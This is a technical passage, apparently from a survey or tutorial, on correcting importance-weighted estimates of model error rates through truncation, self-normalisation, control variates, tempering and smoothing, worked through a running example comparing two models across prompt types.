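The loss of accuracy is modest, but the effect on confidence intervals is more severe. Ionides proved that with a ceiling of √n and a bounded loss, the estimate's distribution approaches normality even if the untruncated variance is infinite. An evaluator might therefore report the usual 95% interval of about two standard errors on each side. In this example the bias is 2.5 standard errors, so fewer than a third of those intervals would contain the true value. With a larger sample, even fewer would, because the bias shrinks more slowly than the standard error.

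In an example from Wang and Goel, inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 in the source and the weight is 1/(2√x). This gives k = 1/2, the boundary between finite and infinite variance. A ceiling of τ removes exactly 1/(4τ) of the target, so a ceiling of 25 removes 1%. With 10,000 examples and a ceiling of √n = 100, the missing share is 0.25%, well below the standard error of about 1.4% for the average truncated weight. Truncation works well here because the largest weights, though unbounded, belong to a very small part of the target.

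In some applications the exact ceiling makes little difference. *Beyond IPS* (2026), a study of advertising systems, tested several ceilings in a simulation with seven levels of overlap between the logged and new policies. At every level, the average errors with ceilings of 10, 20 and 100 were within 0.52 percentage points of one another. Lowering the ceiling to 1 does matter, because no example can then count for more than it does in a plain average.

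*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tested ceilings of 5, 10 and 50 on methods for choosing which people should receive a limited treatment. In this benchmark, the median change in error was zero at every ceiling, even in a setting where the largest weights reached 50. The variance came from many moderately large weights, which a ceiling high enough to avoid serious bias does not reduce.

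### Truncating the weight or the weighted loss

An evaluator can truncate the product of weight and loss instead of the weight. If the loss is always 0 or 1, the two methods are identical, because the product is either zero or the weight itself. They differ when losses vary in size. Suppose the loss is measured in dollars and a mistake on one chat prompt cost $1,000. The prompt's weight of 0.556 is far below a ceiling of 10, so truncating the weight leaves its contribution of $556 unchanged. Truncating the product at 10 would reduce that contribution to $10.

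Ionides prefers to truncate the weight because the largest losses contribute a great deal to the true average. He adds that with a reasonable proposal, very large weights should usually come with small losses, so truncating them changes the estimate little. Evaluators can try to arrange this if they design their own proposal, but not if they inherit a benchmark. This fails in the running example, where the prompts with the highest error rate have the largest weight. A ceiling on the weight can also stay the same for every model and metric, while a ceiling on the product has to change when the loss is in cents instead of dollars.

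Truncating the product can be preferable because the product's spread determines the variance. Orenstein (2018), in *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization*, proved that lowering a ceiling on the product never increases the variance. (Winsorisation means replacing values beyond a limit with the limit.) If the loss is never negative, lowering the ceiling also never reduces the size of the bias. Truncating only the weight can increase the variance. With the ideal proposal described earlier, every product has the same value, so the estimate doesn't vary, but truncating some of the weights would make the products unequal. For an error rate, the two methods coincide, so Orenstein's results apply to both.

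### Choosing the ceiling from the data

A ceiling of √n takes no account of the losses or of how the weights in the sample are distributed. Ionides also proposed choosing the ceiling that minimises an estimate of the mean squared error, which the evaluator calculates for each candidate as follows:

1. Subtract the untruncated estimate from the truncated one. The difference is an unbiased estimate of the bias.
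2. Square it, and subtract an estimate of its variance. The subtraction is necessary because squaring a noisy number makes it too large on average.
3. Add an estimate of the variance of the truncated average.

For a sample of 1,000 benchmark prompts with exactly the expected numbers of errors, the estimated bias at a ceiling of 10 is −8 points, and the estimated mean squared error is 64 − 16 + 4.5 = 52.5 squared points. This error estimate is 36 without truncation and lowest at a ceiling of about 22.5, close to the best possible ceiling of 24.

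Ionides tried this method on the normal example and on a model of cholera epidemics, calculating the probability of one month's reported cases in a population of 2.5 million. In both, it did nearly as well as the best fixed ceiling, as did a ceiling of √n. In small samples of the cholera model it did slightly better than the best fixed ceiling, because it can adapt to each sample. It also worked in the normal example when the untruncated variance was infinite, although the estimated mean squared error then has no defined expectation.

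The method's weakness is that it can learn about the bias only from the large weights in the sample. Suppose that the sample contains m legal errors. For any ceiling between 2.22 and 30, the estimated squared bias works out to

(30 − τ)² × m(m − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

This is zero when m is 0 or 1. With one legal error, truncation therefore appears to reduce the variance with no drawback, and the method lowers the ceiling to 2.22 or less. In a sample of 100 prompts, the estimated error rate is then typically about 5% or lower, whereas the untruncated estimate would be about 33%. About 9% of samples of 1,000 prompts contain fewer than two legal errors, as do about 94% of samples of 100. Ionides acknowledges that truncation makes the most difference where its bias is hardest to estimate.

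Orenstein's method chooses a ceiling without estimating the bias directly. The evaluator lists some candidate ceilings and calculates the truncated estimate and its standard error at each. Starting from the highest candidate, the evaluator moves down the list as long as the new estimate is close enough to the estimates at all the higher ceilings. Two estimates are close enough if they differ by at most c · t times the average of their standard errors, where c is 1 + √5, or about 3.2, and the evaluator chooses t. The evaluator then uses the last ceiling that passed.

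For a non-negative loss, Orenstein proved that, with a certain probability, the resulting error is at most 4.25 times the smallest sum of bias and t standard errors among the candidates. The proof doesn't require a finite variance, but the guaranteed probability is low unless the sample is very large. In Orenstein's example, with five candidates and t = 3, a guarantee of about 90% requires 100 million draws. Orenstein considers the bound very loose and used t = 1/√n in the simulations, which is too small for the theorem to guarantee anything.

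In the running example, the choice of t can determine whether the method accepts a ceiling of 10. With 1,000 prompts in the expected proportions, the estimate is 15% without truncation and 7% with this ceiling, and their standard errors average about 4 points. If t is 1, the permitted difference is 13 points, so the method accepts the ceiling and its bias of 8 points. With Orenstein's value of t, the permitted difference is 0.4 points, so the method rejects the ceiling. If the sample contains no legal errors, the two estimates are identical and the method accepts the ceiling for any t.

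On four artificial problems, each with 1,000 draws and 10,000 repetitions, Orenstein compared the method with a ceiling of √n and with a ceiling chosen by cross-validation. The method often had the lowest error, and cross-validation often set the ceiling too low. Wang and Goel argue that cross-validation can also be unreliable when the weights are estimated and have a heavy tail. Its criterion for choosing between ceilings then depends on the squared weights, so a different random split of the data can lead to a very different ceiling.

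A harder test was to estimate how many paths cross a 10 × 10 grid from corner to corner without touching themselves, which is about 1.56 × 10²⁴. The average product of weight and loss is therefore about 10²⁴, so a ceiling of √n, which was 100 here, would be useless. Orenstein used candidate ceilings from 10²¹ to 10²⁸ and three proposals of increasing quality. The table gives the mean squared errors for the worst and best proposals, in units of 10⁴⁸.

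| Method | Worst proposal | Best proposal |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 20.7 | 0.031 |
| Orenstein's method | 1.33 | 0.031 |
| Cross-validation | 2.46 | 2.30 |
| Fixed ceiling of 10²⁵ | 2.43 | 1.36 |

Always answering zero would give a mean squared error equal to the square of the true answer, which is also about 2.43 × 10⁴⁸. With the worst proposal, cross-validation and the fixed ceiling were therefore no more accurate than always answering zero. With the best proposal, plain weighting worked well, and a badly chosen ceiling made it much less accurate. Orenstein's method avoided this loss of accuracy, but its typical error was still about 74% with the worst proposal.

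Liang, Jiang and Fu (2025), in *New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling*, derive a ceiling from a theoretical bound on the error. For a bounded loss, the evaluator needs a number α between 1 and 2 for which the average of w^α under the source, written I, is finite. If no loss exceeds 1, the bias is at most I · τ^(1−α) and the variance at most I · τ^(2−α)/n. Minimising a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ gives a ceiling proportional to

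(n · I / ln(2/δ))^(1/α).

If the weights have finite variance, α can be 2 and the ceiling again grows as √n. With heavier tails, α must be smaller and the ceiling grows faster.

The main benefit of truncation is protection against rare, very large errors. With α = 2, reducing the chance of exceeding a given error from 5% to 0.1% can, in the worst case, require about 50 times as many examples for the plain weighted average. The truncated estimate requires only about twice as many, provided that the evaluator resets the ceiling for the new probability. Ceilings set this way can be much higher than those that minimise the mean squared error. For 100 prompts in the running example, with α = 2 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a ceiling of about 28, whereas a ceiling of 8.6 minimises the mean squared error.

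In one of their simulations, Liang and colleagues estimated the mean of a beta distribution using 50,000 draws from a much narrower one. Over 5,000 repetitions, truncation reduced the mean squared error from about 0.01 to 0.0008. The 0.01 figure is unreliable because the untruncated estimate has infinite variance in this example. When the two distributions were closer together, truncation only halved the error.

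Liang and colleagues knew both distributions in this simulation, so they could calculate I exactly. An evaluator who has only a sample must estimate it from the observed weights. The largest weights contribute most to the average of w^α, so a sample that misses them can give an estimate of I that is far too low. Sanz-Alonso's estimate of the mean squared weight was far too low even with 100 million draws. If the estimate of I is too low, the ceiling and the calculated bound on the bias will be too low as well.

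### Raising small weights as well

Lichtenberg and colleagues try to offset the downward bias instead of limiting it. Their method, double clipping, truncates large weights at a ceiling U and raises small weights to a floor of 1/L, where U and L are at least 1. For a non-negative score, the ceiling biases the estimate downward and the floor biases it upward, and the total bias is the sum of the two. As U and L approach 1, every weight approaches 1 and the estimate approaches the unweighted source average.

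They tested the method on simulated logs of 300 choices among eight actions, setting U equal to L and repeating the experiment 100 times. The floor offset part of the bias, and the mean squared error was lower than with a ceiling alone. But they had no method for choosing the two constants, and they left open when double clipping has less bias than ordinary truncation.

The two biases come from different examples, so they may not cancel. In the running example, the ceiling reduces the contribution of legal prompts, while the floor increases that of chat prompts. Model A rarely fails on chat prompts, so even the highest permitted floor, a weight of 1, only raises its expected estimate from 7.0% to 7.8%. The same floor raises model B's from 7.4% to 9.8%. The true error rates are 15% for A and 11.4% for B, so double clipping brings both estimates closer to the truth but widens the margin by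 which A wrongly appears better.

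## Dividing by the sum of the weights

A sample of 1,000 benchmark prompts should contain 10 legal prompts, but by chance it may contain 15. If model A fails on 6 of them, the plain weighted average rises to 21%, even though the model has failed on exactly the expected 40% of legal prompts. The weights show what went wrong, because they add up to about 1,150 instead of 1,000. The normalised estimate corrects for this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of examples:

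Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The normalised estimate for this sample is 18.3%. If the sample contains 5 legal prompts and 2 legal errors, the plain estimate is 9.0% and the normalised one 10.6%. If it contains the expected 10 legal prompts and the model happens to fail on 6, the weights add up to 1,000 and both estimates are 21%. Normalising partly corrects for an unrepresentative mixture of prompts, but not for chance variation in the number of errors within one kind of prompt.

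### Range, constants and unknown scale

The normalised estimate is a weighted average of the observed losses, so unlike the plain estimate, it can't fall outside their range. For example, in a sample of 100 prompts that includes four legal prompts, all of which the model gets wrong, the plain estimate of the error rate is about 123% and the normalised estimate is 65%.

If every loss is the same, the normalised estimate equals that loss, whereas the plain estimate multiplies it by the average weight. Adding a constant to every loss shifts the normalised estimate by that constant. The normalised estimates of error rate and accuracy therefore always add to 100%.

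Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, show why this matters when a developer picks the best of many models from one log. Suppose there are k possible prompts and k possible responses, the old model responded at random, and no prompt occurs twice in the log. The loss is −2 for the right response and −1 for any other. A new model that always repeats the logged response has a weight of k on every example, so its plain estimate is −k or lower, although no model can do better than −2. Adding 2 to every loss makes zero the lowest possible loss, and a model that never gives a logged response then gets an estimate of zero because all its weights are zero. With the original losses, the normalised estimate for the first model is between −2 and −1. For the second model, the normalised estimate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined and so can't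 be mistaken for a good score.

Normalising also removes the need to know the scale of the weights, because any constant factor cancels. In the running example, the weights of chat, programming and legal prompts are in the ratio 1 : 4 : 54. With these numbers as weights, the expected sample has weighted errors of 18 + 36 + 216 = 270 and a total weight of 900 + 360 + 540 = 1,800, which again gives 15%. Bayesian statisticians usually normalise for this reason, since they often know the target probability only up to a constant.

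However, normalising makes the coverage condition stricter. Owen (2025) points out in *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations* that the source must cover the whole target, including the parts where the loss is zero, because they still count in the denominator. Suppose half of the office's prompts were chat prompts, the model never failed on them, and the benchmark contained none. The plain estimate, with correct weights, would still be right on average, but the normalised estimate would be about twice the true error rate because the sum of the weights would leave out the chat prompts.

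### Bias and variance

Write A for the average of the weighted losses and W for the average weight, so that the normalised estimate is A/W. Its error is

A/W − μ = (A − μW) / W.

The numerator is the average of w(ℓ − μ), which has expectation zero. In a large sample, W is close to one, so 1/W is approximately 1 − (W − 1) and the error splits into two terms.

1. The main term is A − μW. It adds no bias, and its variance is (1/n) × E_s[w²(ℓ − μ)²].
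2. The smaller term is −(A − μW)(W − 1). Its expectation is −(1/n) × E_s[w²(ℓ − μ)], which is the leading bias.

*Simulating general noise nearly as cheaply as Pauli noise* (2025), a paper on quantum computing, derives the same bias with a Taylor expansion. For model A, the mean of w²ℓ is 3.65 and the mean squared weight is 9.72, so

bias ≈ −(3.65 − 0.15 × 9.72)/n = −2.2/n

variance ≈ (3.65 − 2 × 0.15 × 3.65 + 0.15² × 9.72)/n = 2.77/n.

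Normalising reduces the estimate's variance from 3.63/n to 2.77/n. With 1,000 prompts, this lowers the standard error from 6.0 points to 5.3 and adds a bias of only −0.2 points. About 2.2 of the 2.77 comes from chance variation in which prompts of each kind the model fails on, which normalising can't reduce.

The gain is larger if the developer counts correct answers instead of errors. The plain estimate of accuracy has a variance of 5.35/n, because model A's correct answers include more of the heavily weighted legal prompts than its errors do. The normalised estimate has a variance of 2.77/n either way.

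The bias is negative when examples with large weights have above-average losses. In a sample of one, for instance, the weight cancels, so the estimate is that example's loss, and its expectation is the benchmark error rate of 3.1% rather than the target error rate. As the sample grows, the expected estimate moves to the target rate, so the bias shrinks towards zero, unlike the bias from a fixed ceiling on the weights. *BR-SNIS* (Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues, 2022) reduces the bias further by repeatedly resampling the same weighted examples, without increasing the variance.

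Both formulas are approximations for large samples. With 100 prompts, the bias is about −2.0 points instead of −2.2 and the standard error about 14 points instead of 17. An evaluator can estimate the variance from the sample as

Σ wᵢ²(ℓᵢ − estimate)² / (Σ wᵢ)²,

but the result depends on which weights happen to be in the sample. About 37% of samples of 100 prompts contain no legal prompt at all. The normalised estimate is then typically about 4%, with an apparent standard error of about 3 points, when the true error rate is 15%.

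### The weights as a control variate

A control variate is a quantity whose true average is known and which tends to rise and fall with the quantity being estimated. The weights qualify, because their true average is one. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* uses them to correct the plain estimate:

A − β(W − 1).

If the average weight is too high, the weighted losses are probably too high as well, and the correction subtracts something. For any β fixed in advance the estimate stays unbiased. The variance is lowest at

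β* = Cov(w, wℓ) / Var(w),

where it equals the plain variance times 1 − ρ², with ρ the correlation between the weights and the weighted losses. For model A, β* is 3.50/8.72, or 0.40, and the variance falls from 3.63/n to 2.22/n. In the sample with 15 legal prompts, the corrected estimate is 15.1%, compared with 18.3% after normalising.

Normalising is nearly the same correction with a different β. The main term of its error, A − μW, is exactly the error of the corrected estimate with β = μ. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, proved that for bounded losses and weights the two mean squared errors differ only by a term of order 1/n². Normalising therefore has a higher variance than the best correction, by

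(μ · Var(w) − Cov(w, wℓ))² / (n · Var(w)),

unless β* happens to equal μ. For model A the difference is 0.55/n. Khan and Ugander (2021), in *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation*, take another route to the same end: they divide by a mixture of the sample size and the sum of the weights, and let the data choose the mixture that minimises the variance.

In practice the evaluator has to estimate β*. Using the same data to do this creates a bias of order 1/n, as normalising does, but estimating β* on separate parts of the data avoids this bias. The corrected estimate can also fall outside the range of possible losses. For example, if β is 0.40 and a small sample has no errors and an average weight of 1.3, the estimated error rate is −12%. Jeunen and Gupta still regard normalising as a convenient default for very small samples, but recommend the estimated correction once there is a modest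 amount of data.

*Robust importance-weighted cross-validation* tested the correction by using it to choose a classifier's tuning parameter. Over 100,000 repetitions of an artificial problem with 50 labelled source examples, the correction made almost no difference on average. In the 10% of data sets whose weights varied most, the parameters chosen with the plain estimate were much worse than in the other data sets, but those chosen with the corrected estimate were no worse. When the task was to predict high-ozone days from weather records, large weights had essentially no effect on the corrected method's results.

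### When normalising hurts

The corrected estimate's variance is a quadratic function of β with its minimum at β*, and the plain estimate has β = 0. Moving from 0 to μ therefore lowers the variance only if β* is more than half of μ. This condition fails when the losses occur mainly on examples with small weights.

Suppose model C fails on 20% of chat prompts, 20% of programming prompts and no legal prompts, so its target error rate is 14%. Its plain estimate has a variance of 0.12/n, because the legal prompts contribute nothing to the sum. Normalising includes their weights, 30 each, in the denominator, which raises the variance to 0.29/n.

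A proposal designed for rare events is an extreme case of this, because a good one produces the event often, with tiny weights. If the proposal produces only the event, every loss is 1, so the normalised estimate is 1 whatever the true probability. In the earlier example, one response in 100,000 is harmful. The table gives the standard error of the estimated rate, as a percentage of the true rate, for 10,000 responses from proposals that raise the probability of every harmful response by the same factor.

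| Harmful share of the proposal's responses | Plain estimate | Normalised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 1% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.03% | 32% |
| 100% | 0 (exact) | always 1 |

In the third row, the sample contains about ten harmless responses with weights of about 1,000 each. Their weights make up nearly all of the denominator, so the estimate changes considerably if the sample happens to contain seven or thirteen of them instead. Owen shows that the proposal that minimises the standard error of a normalised estimate produces the rare event half of the time. In this example, that minimum is the 2% in the second row.

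If the evaluator can compute both probabilities exactly, the solution is the plain estimate. If the probabilities are known only up to a constant, Owen describes methods that draw separate samples for the numerator and the denominator. Owen's own method samples separately from the cases above and below the unknown mean, then solves for the value at which the two sides balance, so the samples don't have to approximate the whole target.

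The same failure can occur by accident when the sample is too small. In their proof for the normalised estimate, Chatterjee and Diaconis choose a loss that is 1 on examples with moderate weights and 0 on examples with very large weights. A sample that is too small probably contains only examples with moderate weights, so the estimate is exactly 1 even if most of the target distribution lies on the others. The estimate doesn't look unstable because every observed loss is 1, although an average weight far below one would be a warning sign.

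### Truncating and normalising together

An evaluator can apply a ceiling and then divide by the sum of the truncated weights. With a ceiling of 10, the average truncated weight in the running example is 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.80. Model A's expected truncated estimate was 7%, so the combined estimate tends to 7%/0.80 = 8.75%.

This is the error rate model A would have in an office with 62.5% chat prompts, 25% programming prompts and 12.5% legal prompts. Normalising spreads the missing 20% of the target over all the prompts in proportion to their truncated weights, instead of giving it a loss of zero. This amounts to assuming that the missing part is like the rest, which is false here because the missing part is all legal prompts.

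Gilotte and colleagues give a formula for the bias that remains in large samples. Write r for the fraction of its weight that an example keeps, which is 1/3 for legal prompts and 1 for the others. Then

bias = Cov_t(ℓ, r) / E_t[r],

where Cov_t is the covariance over the target. For model A this is −0.05/0.80, or −6.25 points, compared with −8 for truncation alone. The bias is zero if the loss is unrelated to how much weight the ceiling removes. The table compares the four estimates by mean squared error, in squared percentage points.

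| Benchmark prompts | Plain | Normalised | Ceiling of 10 | Ceiling of 10, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 363 | 210 | 109 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 36 | 27 | 68 | 46 |
| 10,000 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 64 | 40 |

Normalising doesn't correct the reversed ranking of models A and B. Model B's combined estimate tends to 9.25%, so model A still appears better. When two models answer the same prompts, their weights are identical, and normalising divides both estimates by the same number. Normalising can change a ranking only when the models have different weights, as they do when an evaluator compares them using an old model's logs.

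### The comparison at Criteo

Gilotte and colleagues tested this situation in 39 live experiments at Criteo, which covered a few hundred billion recommendations. They left out estimates without a ceiling, normalised or not, because the confidence intervals would have been too wide to ever support a decision.

They also tested two refinements, motivated by a small example. Suppose registered customers make up 10% of visitors. A new system raises their average value from 10 to 12, while the average for the other 90% stays at 1, so the overall average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. If truncation removes 30% of the weight for registered customers and none for the others, the normalised estimate is (0.1 × 0.7 × 12 + 0.9 × 1)/0.97, or about 1.8. This is below the original 1.9, so the improvement looks like a loss. Normalising within each group gives the correct 2.1.

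The "piecewise" method does this for groups of visits with similar predicted value. The "pointwise" method does it for each visit, using recommendations drawn from the new system to estimate how much weight the ceiling removes from that visit.

| Method (ceiling of 100) | Correlation with online result | Predicted improvements that were real | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated | −0.15 ± 0.35 | 28% | 64% |
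| Truncated and normalised | 0.24 ± 0.18 | 47% | 33% |
| Piecewise | 0.36 ± 0.22 | 53% | 28% |
| Pointwise | 0.49 ± 0.13 | 56% | 16% |

Normalising roughly halved the share of missed improvements, because it scaled the new system's score back up. The methods ranked as the bias formula would suggest, but with 39 experiments the margins of error are wide. Even with the best method, 44% of the predicted improvements were not real. That was good enough for choosing which ideas to test online, because wasting one experiment on a false alarm is better than missing an improvement that may never be reconsidered.

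In *Self-Normalized Off-Policy Estimators for Ranking*, London, Buchholz and colleagues later extended normalising to ranked lists at Amazon Music. They found in simulations that the resulting estimates could be more accurate than other weighted estimates.

Researchers have also begun to use importance weights inside online experiments instead of as a substitute for them. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) still calls the live experiment the gold standard, but uses the similarity of the two systems to make it more precise. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, explains the gain: when both systems would have made the same recommendation, the user's response adds noise to the comparison and no information about the difference. Jeunen treats the whole experiment as one source that mixes the two systems, and weights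 each response by

(new probability − old probability) / (probability under the mixture).

The weight is zero when both systems are equally likely to make a recommendation. With traffic split equally, it lies between −2 and 2, because the mixture gives every recommendation at least half the probability that either system does. A recommendation that the new system makes 2% of the time and the old one 0.5% has a weight of 4 in the old system's logs, but 1.2 in this experiment. Jeunen proved that, with the best β, this estimate never has a higher variance than the usual difference between the two groups' averages.

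## Shrinking or smoothing large weights

A ceiling of 10 reduces weights of 11 and 1,000 to 10 and leaves a weight of 9 unchanged. Tempering, the power-mean correction and logarithmic smoothing instead shrink weights gradually, and the largest weights shrink most. Pareto smoothing fits a curve to the largest weights and replaces them with values from the curve.

### Tempering

Tempering raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1 and then normalises. A power of 1 keeps the full weights, and a power of 0 gives the unweighted average. With a power of 0.5, the weights of chat, programming and legal prompts fall from 0.556, 2.22 and 30 to 0.745, 1.49 and 5.48. Multiplied by the source shares, these come to 0.671, 0.134 and 0.055, which add up to 0.860. Model A's estimated error rate therefore tends to

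(0.671 × 0.02 + 0.134 × 0.10 + 0.055 × 0.40) / 0.860 = 5.7%.

This is the error rate model A would have in an office where 6% of the prompts were about law, instead of 30%. The true rate is 15%.

Shimodaira raised the weights to powers between 0 and 1 when fitting models, where such powers can be the best choice for samples of moderate size. In evaluation, practitioners usually choose the power by looking at the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It expresses the size of the sample as an equivalent number of equally weighted examples.

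Valença, Nakazono and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular foundation models for the estimation of probabilistic quasar photometric redshifts*, chose the power by setting a target for the effective sample size. Astronomers can measure a quasar's redshift, which indicates its distance, from its spectrum, but for most quasars they only have its brightness through a set of filters. The team tested eleven methods of estimating redshift from brightness on 13,538 quasars with known spectra, weighted to resemble the candidates without spectra. With full weights, the effective sample size was only 1.6% of the test set, or about 220 quasars. The team lowered the power until the effective sample size reached 30% of the test set, which happened at a power of about 0.36. This reduces a weight of 99, the highest their procedure allows, to 5.2.

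| | No weights | Power of 0.36 | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast error, TabPFN 2.5 | 0.188 ± 0.002 | 0.239 ± 0.006 | 0.303 ± 0.018 |
| Forecast error, simple linear model | 0.375 ± 0.003 | 0.376 ± 0.006 | 0.338 ± 0.018 |
| Coverage of FlexZBoost's 90% intervals | 88.3% ± 0.3 | 84.2% ± 0.7 | 79.4% ± 2.9 |

TabPFN 2.5 is a pretrained model for tabular data, and FlexZBoost is an established method for estimating redshifts. The forecast error is a score for probability forecasts, and lower is better. Tempering reduced TabPFN's standard error to a third, but it moved the score less than halfway from the unweighted value to the fully weighted one. If the full weights are right, the tempered score is too low by about 0.064, ten times its reported standard error. TabPFN's lead over the linear model is 0.187 without weights, 0.137 with tempered weights and only 0.035 with full weights.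 The true values are uncertain because the fully weighted scores are noisy and a classifier supplied the weights. Valença and colleagues sensibly publish all three versions.

Setting a target for the effective sample size controls the variance without accounting for the bias, because the formula for effective sample size includes the weights but not the losses. In the running example, raising the weights to the power 0.77 gives an effective sample size of 30%.

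| Power | Effective sample size | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.1% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 5.7% | 7.8% |
| 0.77 | 30% | 9.5% | 9.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 15.0% | 11.4% |

At 30%, the estimate is 5.5 points too low for model A and 2.1 points too low for model B, although the weights are identical. The estimate would have no bias for a model that failed equally often on every kind of prompt. Below a power of about 0.76, model A wrongly appears to be better.

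The target is also a percentage of the sample, so the power and the bias stay the same however many prompts the developer labels. With 1,000 prompts, the tempered estimate for model A has a mean squared error of 39 squared percentage points, compared with 27 for the normalised estimate without tempering. With 10,000 prompts, the figures are 31 and 2.8.

### The power-mean correction

Tempering has no maximum weight, since the square root of a huge weight can still be huge. Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2021), in *Subgaussian and Differentiable Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, treat it as one member of a larger family. They replace each weight w by a kind of average of w and 1,

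((1 − λ) · w^s + λ)^(1/s),

where λ, between 0 and 1, determines how far the weight moves towards 1, and s determines the kind of average. If s is 1, this is the ordinary average, which scales large weights down but leaves them as heavy-tailed as before. As s approaches 0, the formula becomes w^(1−λ), which is tempering. If s is negative, no corrected weight can exceed λ^(1/s). Metelli and colleagues concentrate on s = −1, the harmonic mean:

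w / (1 − λ + λw).

The largest possible weight is then 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, a weight of 2.22 becomes 1.98, a weight of 30 becomes 7.7 and a weight of 1,000 becomes 9.9.

Like truncation, the correction guarantees protection against rare, very large errors. Let δ be the probability of error that the evaluator is willing to accept. For the plain weighted average, Metelli and colleagues proved that the margin of error can grow in proportion to 1/√δ as δ falls. With the harmonic correction, it grows only with the square root of ln(1/δ). Statisticians call such an estimate sub-Gaussian. The guarantee requires a finite mean squared weight and a λ chosen for the particular δ:

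λ = √(2 · ln(1/δ) / (3 · n · E_s[w²])).

If the mean squared weight is infinite, a weaker guarantee of the same type still holds.

The harmonic weight is also smooth, unlike a truncated weight, so a developer can differentiate it when training a model on reweighted data. Smoothness makes no difference when evaluating a fixed model.

For 1,000 benchmark prompts and 95% confidence in both directions, the formula gives λ = 0.016. The weight of a legal prompt falls from 30 to 20.5, and model A's expected estimate is 11.2%. The mean squared error is 32, compared with 36 for the plain weighted average and 29 for the best possible ceiling. But the guaranteed margin is 58 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful for an error rate.

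An evaluator who doesn't know the mean squared weight can't calculate λ directly. Metelli and colleagues also give an equation that determines λ from the corrected weights in the sample. The guarantee for this λ holds only if the sample is large enough and the mean cubed weight is finite.

### Logarithmic smoothing

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, started from the guarantee and looked for the estimate that would make it tightest. For a score that is never negative, their estimate is

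(1/n) × Σ (1/λ) · ln(1 + λ · wᵢ · ℓᵢ).

The logarithm acts on the product of weight and score. It leaves small products almost unchanged, because ln(1 + x) is close to x when x is small. With λ = 0.032, a product of 2.2 counts as 2.1, a product of 30 as 21 and a product of 1,000 as 110. The transformed product has no maximum, but its variance is always finite.

The guarantee follows in three steps. Write X for a product wℓ and μ for its true average.

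1. Each factor 1 + λX has expectation 1 + λμ, so the product of these factors over n independent examples has expectation (1 + λμ)ⁿ.
2. A quantity that is never negative exceeds 1/δ times its expectation with probability at most δ. This is Markov's inequality.
3. Taking logarithms and dividing by λn shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is at most (1/λ) · ln(1 + λμ) + ln(1/δ)/(λn). The first term is never larger than μ.

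Subtracting ln(1/δ)/(λn) from the estimate therefore gives a lower limit for the true average. This limit holds even if the weights have infinite variance, but the weights must be correct and the evaluator must fix λ in advance.

As with truncation, the estimate is too low on average. This is cautious for rewards such as clicks, which Sakhi and colleagues work with, but a low estimate of the error rate makes a model look better than it is. A cautious evaluator should therefore apply the method to correct answers. In a sample of 1,000 benchmark prompts with the expected composition, model A's estimated accuracy is 78.6% at λ = 1/√n. The margin for 95% confidence is 9.5 points, so its accuracy is at least 69% and its error rate at most 31%. Applying the method to errors shows only that the error rate is at least 1.9%.

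With the λ that is best for it, the estimate also has a sub-Gaussian guarantee in both directions:

error ≤ 2 × √(E_s[w²ℓ²] · ln(2/δ) / n).

For model A this is 23 points at 95% confidence, compared with 58 for the harmonic correction. Much of the improvement comes from using the squared products, which average 3.65, instead of the squared weights, which average 9.72.

Sakhi and colleagues compared the limits from logarithmic smoothing with earlier ones on classification data sets converted into logs of choices. On one data set with 256 logged choices, the new limit differed from the true value by 36%, compared with 92% for an established limit based on truncated weights. With 16,384 choices, the differences were 3.5% and 14%. Their own improved limit for truncated weights did almost as well as logarithmic smoothing with 256 choices (also 36%) and slightly worse with 16,384 (4.9%). Much of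 the gain over the established limit therefore came from better mathematics for the margin rather than from the shape of the smoothing.

They also used the methods to choose between four systems, including the one that had produced the log. In some of the 110 trials, the plain and normalised estimates selected a system worse than the existing one. Logarithmic smoothing never did, and it found the best system about as often as the normalised estimate.

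*Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) extends the method to logs that arrive in batches, since the original theory for learning covers only a single batch. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) introduces a variant for scores that can themselves be extremely large. It compresses the score along with the weight, and in simulations it had the lowest bias among the low-variance methods.

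Two other variants change the ratio itself. Exponential smoothing raises only the old model's probability to a power, and implicit exploration adds a constant to it. If the new model gives a response 2% of the time and the old one 0.5%, adding 0.5 percentage points to the denominator lowers the weight from 4 to 2. In *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026), exponential smoothing substantially outperformed truncation for training new systems. But the training objectives also differed, so smoothing may not explain the whole improvement. According to the same paper, a more accurate estimate doesn't necessarily lead to a better trained system.

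### Pareto smoothing

Each of these corrections applies a fixed formula to every weight, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. Pareto smoothing instead uses the large weights in the sample to estimate how large such weights should be. It relies on a theorem from the statistics of extremes: for most common continuous distributions, the values above a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. If u is the threshold, the chance that a weight above u also exceeds z is then about

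(1 + k · (z − u)/σ)^(−1/k),

where σ is a scale and k is the tail shape. The variance is infinite above one half, as before, and the mean is infinite too if k is 1 or more.

In the 2024 journal version of their article, Vehtari and colleagues give the following procedure for n weights.

1. Select the M largest weights, where M is 20% of the sample or 3√n, whichever is smaller. The next largest weight is the threshold u.
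2. Fit the generalised Pareto distribution to these M weights, which gives estimates of k and σ.
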